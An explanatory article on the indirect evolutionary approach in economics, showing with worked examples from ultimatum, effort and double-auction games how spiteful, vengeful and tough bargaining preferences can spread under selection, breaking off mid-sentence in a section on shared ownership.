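# How selection acts on stubborn, spiteful and tough preferences in bargaining

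## Preferences that guide choice and payoffs that select preferences

The indirect evolutionary approach models where preferences come from, whereas economists usually take preferences as given and work out what people will do. In this approach, people act on whatever preferences they have, their actions bring them money, food or offspring, and the preferences of those who gain more become more common. The approach suits bargaining because a preference that looks like a handicap might help a bargainer gain more.

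Suppose one person has a sum of money to divide and offers a small share to another, the responder, who can only accept or reject it. The responder finds the offer insulting and rejects it, so neither gets anything. Many people do this in laboratory experiments. *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations* (Huck and Oechssler, 1998) cites three earlier studies in which responders rejected more than 52% of offers below a quarter of the sum. If success decides which preferences spread, how could responders who give up money this way prosper?

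A responder who refuses a very small share loses little but makes the proposer lose a lot. Proposers who expect a refusal may offer more, in which case the responder gains because others react to a known preference. Economists call this a commitment effect. Even if nobody offers more, the responder may end up with a higher payoff than the people hurt by the refusal, which can matter in a small population.

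### Two kinds of payoff

Huck and Oechssler study a simplified version of this situation, the mini ultimatum game. Two players divide a pie of size 2. The proposer can offer 1, an even split, or a small amount e, keeping 2 − e. The split goes ahead if the responder accepts, and both get nothing if the responder rejects.

What a player actually gains is the material payoff, and it alone decides whether the player's type spreads. What a player tries to maximise is the subjective preference, which may be something else. One type of responder in the model cares only about the amount received. The other type gets an extra satisfaction from rejecting an unfair offer, and Huck and Oechssler call its size the revenge parameter. It is larger than e and smaller than 1. With e at 0.1 and the revenge parameter at 0.5, the possible outcomes are these:

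| Offer and reply | Proposer's material payoff | Responder's material payoff | Subjective value to a vengeful responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, accept | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, reject | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1, accept | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1, reject | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

When offered 0.1, the vengeful responder prefers the last row to the one above it and so rejects the offer. The rejection fits the responder's preferences but gives up a material gain of 0.1. A preference that makes its owner refuse materially beneficial deals is a stubborn preference.

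The size of the revenge parameter doesn't matter as long as it exceeds e. All responders above that threshold refuse the same offers and earn the same payoffs, so selection cannot favour one over another. Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt use the same simplification for a trust game in *From Teleology to Evolution*. If the second player gets 1 by exploiting the first player's trust and 0.6 by rewarding it, a conscience that lowers the utility of exploiting by more than 0.4 is enough to make the second player reward trust, and a stronger conscience has no further effect. They set the conscience term to zero when they calculate reproductive success.

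### One turn of the cycle

All the models repeat the same process. Randomly paired members of a population play a game, and each player acts to satisfy his or her own preferences as well as possible. The types of player that earn higher material payoffs then make up a larger share of the population in the next round. Güth and Kliemt (1998) write in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach* that "success feeds back on subjective preferences, and so on."

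When two people are reacting to each other, "as well as possible" usually means a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player would prefer to switch, given what the other is doing. Players judge a switch by their subjective preferences, whatever those are, so an equilibrium can leave one or both of them materially worse off than they could have been.

Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, gives an example of how preferences guide choices and the resulting payoffs select preferences. Two people fish in a common lake. A person who puts in effort x while the other puts in effort y earns (10 − y/2)x − x², so the more one fishes, the less each unit of the other's effort brings in. The population initially consists of people who want only to maximise their own earnings and can see what the other person wants. In equilibrium, each puts in an effort of 4 and earns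 16.

Suppose a few spiteful people arrive, who care about their own earnings minus half of their neighbour's. A spiteful fisher puts in about 4.52 when paired with an ordinary one. This makes the lake less rewarding for the ordinary fisher, who cuts back to about 3.87. The spiteful fisher earns about 16.02 and the ordinary one about 14.98. The improvement from 16 to 16.02 is tiny, but while spiteful people are rare, nearly everyone they meet is ordinary, so they earn more than the rest of the population and their share grows.

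The spread of spite is limited because two spiteful fishers who meet each put in about 4.44 and earn only about 14.81. In a population of just spiteful and self-interested fishers, the figures imply that the spiteful stop earning more on average than the self-interested once they make up about 13% of it.

All this assumes that behaviour settles down before the mix of types has moved much. Sandholm (1998), in *Preference Evolution, Two-Speed Dynamics, and Rapid Social Change*, justifies this assumption on the grounds that people can switch strategies quickly, while the distribution of preferences changes only as the population's membership turns over. In the main model, behaviour adjusts instantly. This simplification is fairly harmless, since a version with finite speeds approaches the same results as behaviour gets faster. In games where it pays to do what others do, a slow drift in preferences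 can make an equilibrium vanish, so that many people switch strategies at once, whereas behaviour changes smoothly in games where it pays to do what others are not doing.

The two speeds also determine what these models explain. Huck and Oechssler say they want to explain the preferences people bring to a laboratory session, not what people learn during it.

### Where the cycle comes to rest

One way to find out which preferences last is to imagine that nearly everyone has the same type, the incumbent, and that a few people of another type, the mutant, enter. The incumbent is evolutionarily stable if it can resist a small share of any mutant the model allows. Write w(x, y) for the material payoff from using strategy x against strategy y, and q for the mutants' share. Strategy x resists strategy y if, for every small enough q above zero,

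(1 − q)·w(x, x) + q·w(x, y) > (1 − q)·w(y, x) + q·w(y, y).

The left side is the incumbents' average payoff and the right side is the mutants'. Because q is small, the comparison depends first on how each type does against incumbents. Payoffs against mutants matter only if the two types do equally well against incumbents.

The comparison is the same for preferences, using the payoffs each side earns from its equilibrium behaviour. Because a game can have several equilibria, Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, call a type stable only if incumbents earn more than mutants in every equilibrium. They call it unstable if some mutant earns more than the incumbents in at least one equilibrium whenever the mutant is rare enough. Some types are therefore neither stable nor unstable. The ordinary fishers at Alger's lake are unstable, because they earn 16 while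 spiteful mutants earn 16.02.

The other way is to follow the shares of the types through time. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, argue that actual predictions require this. The usual assumption is payoff-monotone dynamics, meaning that types with higher material payoffs grow faster, whatever the process. Children may inherit preferences genetically, or pick them up from parents and peers. Sandholm adds a reading in which nobody's preferences change, but people who do well economically take part in more dealings, so others encounter their preferences more often. Market survival can work similarly for firms, if the unprofitable ones shrink or close.

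Selection may also work through imitation. *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?* (Dawid and Dermietzel, 2004) simulates bargainers who look at the earnings of a handful of others and copy whoever earned most. How many others they looked at, and how often, significantly affected how far demands strayed from an equal split. So a result that holds under one plausible process of selection may need checking under another.

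### Evolving strategies instead

Classic evolutionary game theory takes the direct approach, which doesn't model preferences. Each agent has a fixed strategy, and strategies spread or die out according to their payoffs. Huck and Oechssler apply both the direct and indirect approaches to the mini ultimatum game and get opposite results.

In the direct version an agent's strategy consists of an offer, fair or unfair, and a rule for replying, which is either to accept everything or to refuse unfair offers. When two agents play twice, once in each role, the agent named at the left of each row earns:

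| | Fair, refuses | Fair, accepts | Unfair, accepts | Unfair, refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, refuses | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair, accepts | 2 | 2 | 1 + e | 1 + e |
| Unfair, accepts | 1 | 3 − e | 2 | e |
| Unfair, refuses | 1 | 3 − e | 2 − e | 0 |

In a population where everyone makes fair offers and refuses unfair ones, a mutant that makes fair offers but would accept anything earns 2, the same as everyone else, because no one makes unfair offers. Selection therefore doesn't remove such mutants, and they can become common by chance. Once their share exceeds 1/(2 − e), slightly over half, an agent making unfair offers earns more than the others and takes over. Returning to fair offers is harder because it takes a second mutant. In a small group, a mutant that refuses unfair offers can spread, but the agents around it keep making unfair offers because that is their strategy, so a mutant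 that makes fair offers must also appear.

When preferences evolve, the switch to fair offers doesn't require a second mutant. Proposers know how many members of the group would refuse an unfair offer, and when there are enough of them, proposers switch to fair offers because these are more profitable. Huck and Oechssler find that in small enough groups, fair offers almost always prevail in the long run.

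The two approaches don't always disagree this sharply. Berninghaus and colleagues analysed their trust game with a series of models, ranging from one in which people deliberately choose whether to have a conscience to one in which selection works on fixed behaviour, and got much the same results. They argue that the choice of model should depend on whether deliberate choice or selection actually produces the behaviour. Huck and Oechssler acknowledge that the difference is one of degree, since a fixed strategy could in principle contain a reply to every possible state of the population, though they question whether evolution could produce that many different programs in a reasonable time. Sandholm treats the direct approach as a special case. If everyone is so biased that one action looks best whatever others do, the evolution of preferences is just the evolution of strategies.

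### The demand game, and four kinds of hard bargaining

In the mini ultimatum game one player moves first, but in the demand game both players name a share of a pie at the same time. If the two shares add up to no more than the whole pie, each player gets the share they named. Otherwise both get nothing. (Dawid and Dermietzel use a variant that also divides any leftover pie.) Any two demands that add up to exactly the whole pie, such as 70% and 30% or half and half, are best replies to each other and so form a Nash equilibrium. Equilibrium alone therefore doesn't determine how the pie is split.

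*The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen 1997) models two types of bargainer. An obstinate bargainer makes the same demand whatever the opponent does. An adaptive bargainer, which Ellingsen calls "sophisticated", adjusts its demand to what it expects the opponent to do. An adaptive bargainer settles for 30% against an opponent who always demands 70%, but two obstinate bargainers who each demand 70% get nothing.

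Obstinacy in this sense differs from a stubborn preference. Huck and Oechssler's vengeful types refuse unfair offers as responders, but as proposers they calculate like anyone else and make unfair offers when few enough others would refuse them.

Spite, a negative weight on another agent's material payoff, can produce the same refusal. To a spiteful responder, accepting 0.1 while the proposer keeps 1.9 is worth 0.1 minus 1.9 times the size of the weight, so a weight slightly more than 0.05 in size makes rejection attractive. But spite also affects behaviour when there is no offer to resent, as in the lake example.

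Toughness does not require ill will. A tough trader bargains as if its side of a deal were worth more to it than it really is. For example, a tough seller who would break even at a price of 40 bargains as if the break-even price were 50. The seller loses a sale at 45 that would have brought a gain of 5, but may get a better price in the sales that do go through.

### Where the idea came from

In 1976 the economist Gary Becker ended an article on altruism by suggesting that "selection over time of traits having greater genetic fitness and survival value" might largely explain the preferences economists take as given. Collins (2011), in *Rotten kids and altruism*, quotes the passage as one of the earliest statements of the case for combining economics with evolutionary biology. Jack Hirshleifer took up the same theme in *Economics from a Biological Viewpoint* (1977). According to Collins (2013),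 in *Economics from a biological viewpoint*, Hirshleifer objected that Becker gave agents arbitrary levels of altruism and showed what followed, without using biology to find out what their tastes would be.

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, added a strategic argument. Blushing when lying is a disadvantage in the moment, but a reputation as a blusher can be a great advantage in dealings that require trust. Güth and Yaari (1992) gave the approach the form that later modellers adopted, using a small game in which a taste for reciprocity turned out to be evolutionarily stable. Alger and Weibull, who credit Güth and Kliemt with naming the approach, see these results as confirming Thomas Schelling's 1960 observation that commitment can be a strategic advantage.

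Güth and Yaari assume that players can recognise each other's preferences. Huck and Oechssler think that people usually can't, partly because every responder has a reason to pretend to be vengeful.

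## How a visible preference changes what opponents do

Suppose the proposer in the mini ultimatum game can see the responder's type before making an offer. A vengeful responder would reject an offer of 0.1, leaving the proposer with nothing, so the proposer offers 1. If the responder cares only about money, the proposer offers 0.1 and keeps 1.9. The vengeful responder earns ten times as much as the other type and never has to reject an offer.

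Both types make the same offers as proposers, so their earnings differ only when they are responders. The vengeful type earns 0.9 more in that role however common either type is, so its share of the population grows until everyone is vengeful.

A responder who cares only about money could threaten to refuse an offer of 0.1, but the threat would not work, because a proposer who can see the responder's preferences knows that the responder will be better off accepting once the offer is made. The same threat works for a vengeful responder, who would rather refuse, and this is the simplest form of the commitment effect.

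The same effect explains Güth and Yaari's 1992 result on reciprocity. According to Gamba (2011), in *On the Evolution of Preferences*, they regarded the visibility of preferences as the main cause. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, used the same approach to ask why anyone would retaliate after the damage is done. He answered that mutants with an incentive to retaliate reproduce more successfully.

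Güth and Yaari let only a few types compete, so they showed only that reciprocity does better than those rivals. The choice of rivals matters. If the proposer could offer any amount, a responder known to refuse anything below 1.5 would earn more than one who settles for 1. Herold and Kuzmics note that when every possible preference may enter, evolutionarily stable preferences can support only efficient outcomes.

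### A small bias gains more than it costs

In the mini ultimatum game, a preference either changes behaviour completely or not at all. To see what a slight bias does, we need a game in which people can adjust their behaviour by small amounts, like the fishing game at Alger's lake. A general version of that game has two players who choose efforts x_i and x_j, and player i's material payoff is

x_i(k + b·x_j − x_i).

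Here k is the return on the first bit of effort when the other player makes no effort, and b measures how the other player's effort changes that return. The lake example used k = 10 and b = −1/2, but the arithmetic is simpler with k = 1 and b = −1. Two players who care only about their own earnings then each choose an effort of 1/3 and earn 1/9, or about 0.111.

Suppose player i has a visible preference that leads to an effort of 0.4 instead. If the other player stayed at 1/3, player i would earn about 0.107, a loss of 0.0044. But the other player's best reply to an effort of x_i is (1 − x_i)/2, so they lower their effort to 0.3. This adds 0.0133 to player i's earnings, bringing them to 0.12.

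If player i raises effort by only half as much, the loss falls to a quarter, about 0.0011, while the gain falls by only slightly more than half, to about 0.0061. The loss shrinks faster because player i started at the effort that maximised earnings, where the earnings curve is flat and a small change in effort barely reduces earnings. The other player's effort was not at the level that was best for player i, so even a small retreat by the other player raises player i's earnings. A small enough bias towards more effort therefore always gains player i more than it loses. A small bias towards less effort would make the other player fish harder, and player i would lose from both changes in effort.

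All of this depends on the opponent adjusting. Against someone who always puts in 1/3, player i suffers the loss and gets no gain. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* lists a key limitation of such models, which is that they assume agents always play a best response given their preferences and beliefs.

### Why some distortion pays in almost every game

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, turned this reasoning into a general theorem. They consider any family of distortions of a player's material payoff, indexed by a degree t. When t is zero, the player maximises material payoff alone. If the distortion is a concern for the other player's payoff, for example, a positive t means altruism and a negative t means spite.

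Write π for player i's material payoff. As t moves away from zero, π changes at the rate

(∂π/∂x_i)·(dx_i/dt) + (∂π/∂x_j)·(dx_j/dt).

The part involving x_i is the direct effect of player i's own change in behaviour. It is zero, because an undistorted player has already chosen x_i to maximise π. The part involving x_j is the indirect effect, which comes from the opponent's response. It is zero only if the opponent doesn't respond, or if a small change in the opponent's action wouldn't affect player i.

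Heifetz and colleagues prove that for almost every combination of payoffs and distortions, the indirect effect is not zero, so some degree of the distortion, positive or negative, earns more than none against an opponent who has no distortion. Payoff-monotone dynamics therefore can't lead to a population made up entirely of people who maximise material payoff. If a population came close to that state, people with a slight distortion in the right direction would earn more than the rest and multiply. Alger and Weibull similarly conclude in their survey that when people know each other's preferences, evolution destabilises pure material self-interest in virtually all games.

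"Almost every" here means that the exceptions have measure zero, like a single point on a line, when payoffs and distortions vary over a rich enough family with finitely many parameters. One exception is b = 0 in the effort game, where neither player affects the other. Heifetz and colleagues also prove a version covering all sufficiently smooth payoffs and distortions.

The theorem needs several conditions:

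- Actions must vary continuously and payoffs must be smooth.
- The equilibrium must be in pure strategies and lie inside the range of possible actions. At the edge of the range, a slight bias may not change behaviour at all.
- The equilibrium must be locally unique, which means that no other equilibrium lies arbitrarily close to it.

The demand game doesn't meet these conditions, because payoffs drop abruptly to zero when the demands exceed the pie, and every exact division is an equilibrium with others right next to it. Infinitely repeated games also tend to have too many equilibria. In such games, the effect of a small bias depends on which equilibrium the players move to, and Heifetz and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is then no longer predictive.

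Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't determine whether spite or altruism will spread. It also doesn't guarantee that the population reaches a stable state, or that everyone who maximises material payoff disappears.

Sending a delegate with known preferences to bargain has the same effect as having those preferences oneself, so Heifetz and colleagues conclude that in almost every strategic interaction a player can gain from hiring some delegate whose preferences differ from the player's own. *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences* (Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi, 1999) gives a business example in which two firms choose how much to produce. The owner of one firm can pay its manager partly for profit relative to the average of the two firms, and the rival knows the contract. In equilibrium the contract always puts some weight on relative profit, even though the owner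 cares only about the firm's own profit.

### When observation is noisy

The theorem assumes that players see each other's preferences perfectly. When they don't, the game typically has many equilibria close together, so Heifetz and colleagues could not extend the theorem to noisy observation in general. They instead analysed a version of the effort game that has a single equilibrium. In this version, players may over- or underestimate k, and each sees the other's bias plus a random error of limited size.

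Biases survive in this case too. With the lake's numbers, the formula implies that the population converges to people who overestimate the true k of 10 by about 0.53, the same bias as with perfect observation. Overconfident fishers put in more effort and others cut back in response, so a moderate amount of overconfidence gains a fisher more than it loses.

The limit on the error's size matters because it lets players tell an unbiased opponent from a sufficiently biased one. If preferences are completely hidden, the commitment effect disappears, and in several models maximising material payoff is stable.

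Players who interact for long enough may not need to see each other's preferences because, as Heifetz and colleagues point out, simple adaptation can lead to the same equilibrium. In the earlier game with k = 1 and b = −1, suppose an ordinary player faces someone whose spite would lead to an effort of 0.4 in equilibrium, and both start at 1/3. The spiteful player moves to 0.389, the ordinary player replies with 0.306, and after one more round they are at 0.398 and 0.301. The ordinary player has lowered its effort without knowing anything about the opponent's preferences.

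This helps when the same pair meets repeatedly, but it doesn't explain how a stranger would recognise a committed type in a single encounter. Gamba quotes the economist Larry Samuelson, who argued in 2001 that models should explain whether preferences become observable instead of assuming that they do. This seems a fair objection to most results in this area, since visibility produces the advantage.

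### The weight that survives

To find out which preference wins in the effort game, suppose each player maximises his or her own material payoff plus a times the other player's. A positive a is altruism and a negative a is spite. Player i's best effort is then

x_i = [k + b(1 + a)x_j]/2.

Suppose everyone has the same weight a and a mutant with a different weight arrives. The mutant's weight matters only through the effort it leads to. If the mutant's effort rises by one unit, an incumbent opponent's effort changes by s = b(1 + a)/2. Taking this response into account, the mutant's material payoff changes at the rate

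k + b·x_j − 2x_i + b·s·x_i.

For a to be stable, this rate must be zero at the incumbents' own effort, since otherwise a mutant with a slightly different weight could earn more. The incumbents' preferences already lead them to an effort where k + b·x_j − 2x_i = −a·b·x_j. Two incumbents choose the same effort, so putting this into the rate leaves a = s. The stable weight equals the change in the opponent's effort when one's own effort rises by one unit. Substituting the expression for s gives a = b(1 + a)/2, or

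a = b/(2 − b).

With b = −1, the stable weight is −1/3, so spite evolves. With k = 1, a player whose weight is in the left column earns:

| Player's weight | Against an opponent with weight 0 | Against an opponent with weight −1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.090 |
| −1/3 | 0.120 | 0.094 |

The spiteful player earns more against either type of opponent, so selection spreads spite through a population of these two types until everyone is spiteful. Everyone then puts in an effort of 3/8 and earns 3/32 (about 0.094), less than the 1/9 (about 0.111) they earned when nobody was spiteful. With equal efforts, the most they could each earn is 1/8, by putting in 1/4.

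More spite isn't always better. Against ordinary players, a weight of −1 earns the most, 0.125. But it earns only 0.083 against opponents with a weight of −1/3, and nothing against another player with a weight of −1. At Alger's lake, the stable weight is −1/5, but the spiteful newcomers had a weight of −1/2, which explains why they could enter but stopped gaining at about 13% of the population. Newcomers with a weight of −1/5 would earn about 16.07 against ordinary fishers and could replace them entirely.

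With b = 1/2, the stable weight is +1/3, so altruism evolves. When k = 1, two ordinary players each earn 0.444. An altruist with this weight earns 0.446 against an ordinary player, who earns 0.465. The altruist earns less than its opponent but more than ordinary players earn from each other, which is enough for altruism to spread in a large population while altruists are rare. Once everyone is an altruist, each earns 0.469, while an ordinary player who enters earns only 0.465.

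### Strategic substitutes and complements

Two players' actions are strategic substitutes when one player doing more makes the other want to do less, and strategic complements when it makes the other want to do more. In the effort game, efforts are substitutes when b is negative and complements when b is positive.

Selection favours the preference that leads to more effort, whether b is negative or positive. When b is negative, a spiteful player works harder because effort hurts the opponent, and benefits because the opponent responds by working less. When b is positive, an altruistic player works harder because effort helps the opponent, who then works harder too.

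The sign of b also determines whether effort helps or harms the other player, so the effort game can't show which of the two properties matters. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* gives a more general rule for games with a unique equilibrium. The sign of the surviving bias is the product of three signs:

- positive if the opponent's action helps the player, and negative if it harms the player;
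- positive if actions are complements, and negative if they are substitutes;
- positive if the bias leads to more of the action, and negative if it leads to less.

Altruists do more of what helps the other player and less of what harms them, so the help-or-harm sign and the more-or-less sign are always the same. The two signs cancel out, so complements favour altruism and substitutes favour spite.

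Suppose two neighbours can both contribute to a flood wall. Although each one's contribution helps the other, each wants to contribute less if the other contributes more. A neighbour known to care little about the other can leave most of the work to them, so selection favours a negative weight on the other's welfare. Selection favours a positive weight between two shops that tend to follow each other's price increases. A shopkeeper known to care somewhat about the rival's profits charges more, the rival follows, and both earn more.

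Preferences can affect whether actions are substitutes or complements. In the effort game, the slope of a player's reply is b(1 + a)/2, which has the opposite sign to b when the weight a is below −1. When b = 3, for example, the formula gives a stable weight of −3, so players with the evolved preference respond to more effort from an opponent by reducing their own, whereas players who care only about their own earnings would increase theirs. *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences* (1999) therefore treats substitutability as a property of the game people play with their evolved preferences, which may differ from the game their material payoffs suggest.

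### How far the proofs reach

Bester and Güth (1994) first analysed the effort game in this way in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, a discussion paper that became a journal article in 1998. They allowed only weights between 0 and 1, and found that altruism was stable when efforts were complements and pure self-interest was stable when they were substitutes. Self-interest was stable for substitutes only because the model excluded negative weights, which represent spite. Bolle (2000), in a reply with the same title, allowed negative weights and found that b/(2 − b) was the stable weight for substitutes as well. Possajennikov (2000), in *On the evolutionary stability of altruistic and spiteful preferences*, extended this result to a wider range of b.

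These results concern only stability. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* shows that the population will also reach the stable weight under any well-behaved payoff-monotone dynamics, provided it starts with every weight from −1 to 1 represented. The proof works only when b is between −2/5 and 1/2 and isn't zero. It therefore doesn't cover b = −1, where a weight of −1/3 can resist mutants but the population might not reach it from every starting point.

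Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi (1997), in *Interdependent Preference Formation*, ask whether someone who cares about relative as well as absolute payoff will earn more than the other people in the same game. In their example, two people use a common resource, and their payoffs are those of the effort game with k = 1 and b = −1. When one of them also cares about relative payoff, that person's effort rises from 0.33 to 0.41 and the other's falls from 0.33 to 0.29. The first person then earns about 0.12 and the other about 0.09.

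In their 1999 paper, Koçkesen and colleagues prove that when actions are complements, a single player who cares about relative payoff earns more than everyone else in any equilibrium where that player acts differently from the others. They get a similar result for substitutes under additional conditions, including that the original game has no lopsided equilibrium. They show why this condition matters with a game in which one player backs down and gets 5 while the other gets 15. The player who cares about relative payoff can be the one who backs down.

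So a concern for getting ahead of others can pay off even when actions are complements, the case in which Bester and Güth found altruism to be stable. The results are compatible because they compare a player's earnings with those of different people. With b = 1/2, a player with a spiteful weight of −1/3 earns 0.437 against an ordinary player, who earns 0.425. But two ordinary players who meet each other earn 0.444 each. Spite of this kind would therefore die out in a large population, although selection would favor it if the spiteful player and one ordinary player were the whole population.

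## Toughness in trade between a buyer and a seller

People haggling over a used car usually don't know what a deal is worth to each other, unlike players in the effort game. The seller doesn't know how much the buyer would pay, the buyer doesn't know how little the seller would take, and both have a reason to exaggerate, so some deals that would benefit both of them fall through. Toughness, a bias that makes traders hold out for more, causes more deals to fail. Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, nevertheless found a class of bargaining procedures under which a population settles at a moderate degree of toughness. Heifetz, Segev and Talley (2004), in *Market Design with Endogenous Preferences*, set out the model and used it to study how the rules of trade affect toughness.

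### A bias on each side

The good is worth s to the seller and b to the buyer. The two values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and each trader knows only their own. Traders would act on these values in an ordinary market, where they take the price as given. But while bargaining, the seller comes to believe that the good is worth s + ε, and the buyer that it is worth only b − τ. Both traders know the sizes of the two biases, ε and τ.

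Four quantities describe how a bargaining procedure performs when nobody is biased. P is the probability of trade, and G is the expected total gain, counting a failed deal as zero. U is the seller's part of G, and V is the buyer's. Since no deal can gain more than 1, G is never larger than P. (The 2004 text has this inequality the wrong way round.)

A seller with bias ε never accepts less than ε, and a buyer with bias τ never pays more than 1 − τ. They can trade only if both perceived valuations lie between these limits, in an interval of length L = 1 − ε − τ. Each valuation does so with probability L. Heifetz, Segev and Talley assume that bargaining inside this interval works as it does without bias, but on a smaller scale. If P is the probability of trade without bias and U is the seller's gain without bias, the probability of trade becomes P·L² and the seller's perceived gain becomes U·L³.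 The third factor of L is there because the gain from each deal shrinks along with the interval.

The seller actually gains more than this. Each sale brings in ε more than the seller thinks, because the good was really worth s and not s + ε. The seller's material payoff is therefore

U·L³ + ε·P·L².

If ε rises slightly, L falls by the same amount, and the payoff changes at the rate

P·L² − 3U·L² − 2ε·P·L.

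The first term is the extra gain on the sales that still go through. The other two are the cost of a smaller interval. The best bias makes the rate zero, so ε = L(P − 3U)/(2P), and by the same reasoning τ = L(P − 3V)/(2P). Adding the two and using L = 1 − ε − τ gives L = 2P/(4P − 3G). The biases that are best against each other are then

ε* = (P − 3U)/(4P − 3G)

for the seller and, with V in place of U, τ* = (P − 3V)/(4P − 3G) for the buyer.

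According to Heifetz, Segev and Talley, the population converges to these biases under any payoff-monotone dynamics, from a wide range of starting points.

The formulas apply when U/P and V/P are both below 1/3. U/P is the seller's average gain per completed sale, so the condition requires that the average sale not be too valuable to risk losing. A procedure that allows only very profitable deals fails the condition, and toughness brings no advantage under it.

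### The sealed-bid double auction

In a sealed-bid double auction, the seller names an asking price and the buyer names a bid. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the midpoint. In the equilibrium that Heifetz, Segev and Talley use, an unbiased seller who values the good at s asks 2s/3 + 1/4, and an unbiased buyer who values it at b bids 2b/3 + 1/12. Sellers with low valuations ask for more than the good is worth to them, and buyers with high valuations bid less than it is worth to them, so they trade only when b exceeds s by at least 1/4. The probability of trade is then P = 9/32, the expected total gain is G = 9/64, and each trader's expected gain is U = V = 9/128.

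The average gain per sale is 1/4 for each side, which is below 1/3, so toughness pays. The formula gives

ε* = τ* = (9/128)/(90/128) = 1/10.

Suppose the seller has this bias and the buyer has none. The seller's asking price rises by 0.075. The buyer, knowing that the seller is tough, raises the bid by 0.025. If the good is worth 0.2 to the seller and 0.8 to the buyer, the price rises from 0.50 to 0.55. If it is worth 0.3 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer, they would have traded at about 0.47 without the bias, but now the seller asks for 0.525 and the buyer bids about 0.508, so they don't trade. The seller gains more from the higher prices than it loses from the sales that fall through.

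Now suppose the buyer is equally tough. The two biases push the price in opposite directions and cancel out, so the first pair trade at 0.50 again. The lost deals don't cancel out. Trade now requires b to exceed s by at least 0.4, which excludes more deals than either bias would alone. The payoffs are:

| Seller's bias | Buyer's bias | Probability of trade | Seller's material payoff | Buyer's material payoff |
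|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.281 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.228 | 0.074 | 0.051 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.228 | 0.051 | 0.074 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.180 | 0.054 | 0.054 |

A trader earns more with the bias than without it, whatever the other side does. But when both traders have it, the probability of trade falls from 9/32 to 9/50, and total gains fall from 9/64 (about 0.141) to 27/250 (0.108). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Little and Zeitzoff (2017), in *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences*, describe a similar trade-off in international conflict, where being irrationally tough secures better bargains but leads to more fighting.

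In this model, no voluntary procedure that splits the gains equally can produce a bias larger than a tenth of the range of valuations. Heifetz, Segev and Talley note that if traders have private valuations and no outside money, G/P is at least 1/2. With an equal split, the formula gives a bias of 1/10 when G/P is 1/2, and the bias falls to zero as G/P rises to 2/3.

### If the bias is hidden or the price is fixed

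The buyer raises the bid only because the seller's bias is visible. If the buyer couldn't see it and kept bidding 2b/3 + 1/12, the auction's formulas imply that a seller with a bias of 0.1 would earn about 0.067, less than the 0.070 an unbiased seller earns. Any other hidden bias would also reduce the seller's earnings, because the unbiased asking price is already the best reply to the buyer's bids. Poulsen (2003), in *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, reports the same dependence on visibility in the ultimatum game, where selection removes all toughness unless the proposer directly observes the responder's commitment to rejecting low offers.

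The model makes the odd assumption that the buyer knows how much the seller exaggerates but not what the good is worth to the seller. This is plausible in a small trading community where people have reputations for being difficult, but much less so between strangers, because the buyer can't tell whether a high asking price comes from a tough seller or from one who really values the good.

The other assumption to check is that bargaining over the new interval is a scaled-down version of bargaining over the original one. This follows from the equilibrium in the double auction, but it may not hold for other procedures. Suppose traders use a posted price of 1/2 and trade whenever both want to. Then P = 1/4 and U = V = 1/16, and the formula again gives a bias of 1/10. But this assumes that the posted price moves to the middle of the new interval, so that a tough seller facing an unbiased buyer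 gets 0.55. If law or custom keeps the price at 1/2, the tough seller turns down sales when the good is really worth between 0.4 and 0.5 to them and gets no higher price in return, so selection would remove toughness even if everyone could see it.

So toughness helps only when the people bargaining can affect the price. Heifetz, Segev and Talley restrict their claim to thin markets, where a buyer and a seller have few alternatives to dealing with each other. A stallholder in a busy market who insisted on more than the going price would just lose customers.

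### Rules that make traders tougher or softer

Because the bias depends on P, G and U, changing the rules of trade can change the bias. One common way to prevent deals from failing is to pay people for reaching agreement. Tax credits for certain purchases do this, as does foreign aid that is conditional on settling a conflict. The threat of costly bankruptcy proceedings works the same way, since a debtor and its creditors save the cost if they agree privately.

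Suppose a tax on all traders funds a subsidy to each trader for every completed deal. If nobody were biased, the best subsidy would be 1/6 to each side. Every deal in which b exceeds s would then go through, and total gains after tax would rise from 9/64 to 1/6, the highest possible.

A subsidy also makes toughness more profitable, because traders have more to gain by holding out. With a subsidy of α to each side, the interval in which unbiased traders can deal has length 1 + 2α, and the equilibrium bias grows in proportion to that length. In the double auction, the subsidy that maximises material gains is now 1/3, which raises each bias from 1/10 to 1/6. Half of this subsidy offsets the traders' toughness, and the other half has the same effect as a subsidy of 1/6 to unbiased traders. Total gains after tax are 1/6, the same as with unbiased traders, but the expected subsidy bill is twice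 as large, at 1/3.

This calculation counts the traders' actual gains, which Heifetz, Segev and Talley call wealth. If it instead counted the gains the traders perceive while bargaining, which they call happiness, the best subsidy would be only 1/18, which would raise the biases to 1/9. The choice of measure matters if the bias is a passing mood, as Heifetz, Segev and Talley suppose, because the traders would later judge the deal by their ordinary valuations.

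Rules can reduce toughness by forbidding deals with small gains. If a court enforced only deals in which b exceeds s by at least 1/2, the average gain per sale would be 1/3 for each side and the bias would disappear. But only an eighth of pairs would trade, and each side would earn 1/24 (about 0.042), which is less than tough traders earn in the ordinary double auction. The rule maximises perceived gains, but the best procedure for material gains without outside money is still one that requires b to exceed s by at least 1/4, even though toughness evolves under it.

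Shared ownership does better. Suppose the buyer already owns a share q of the good and the seller owns the rest. Both submit bids for the whole good, and the higher bidder buys the other's share at a price based on the average of the two bids. For q between 0 and 1/2, each side's equilibrium bias is
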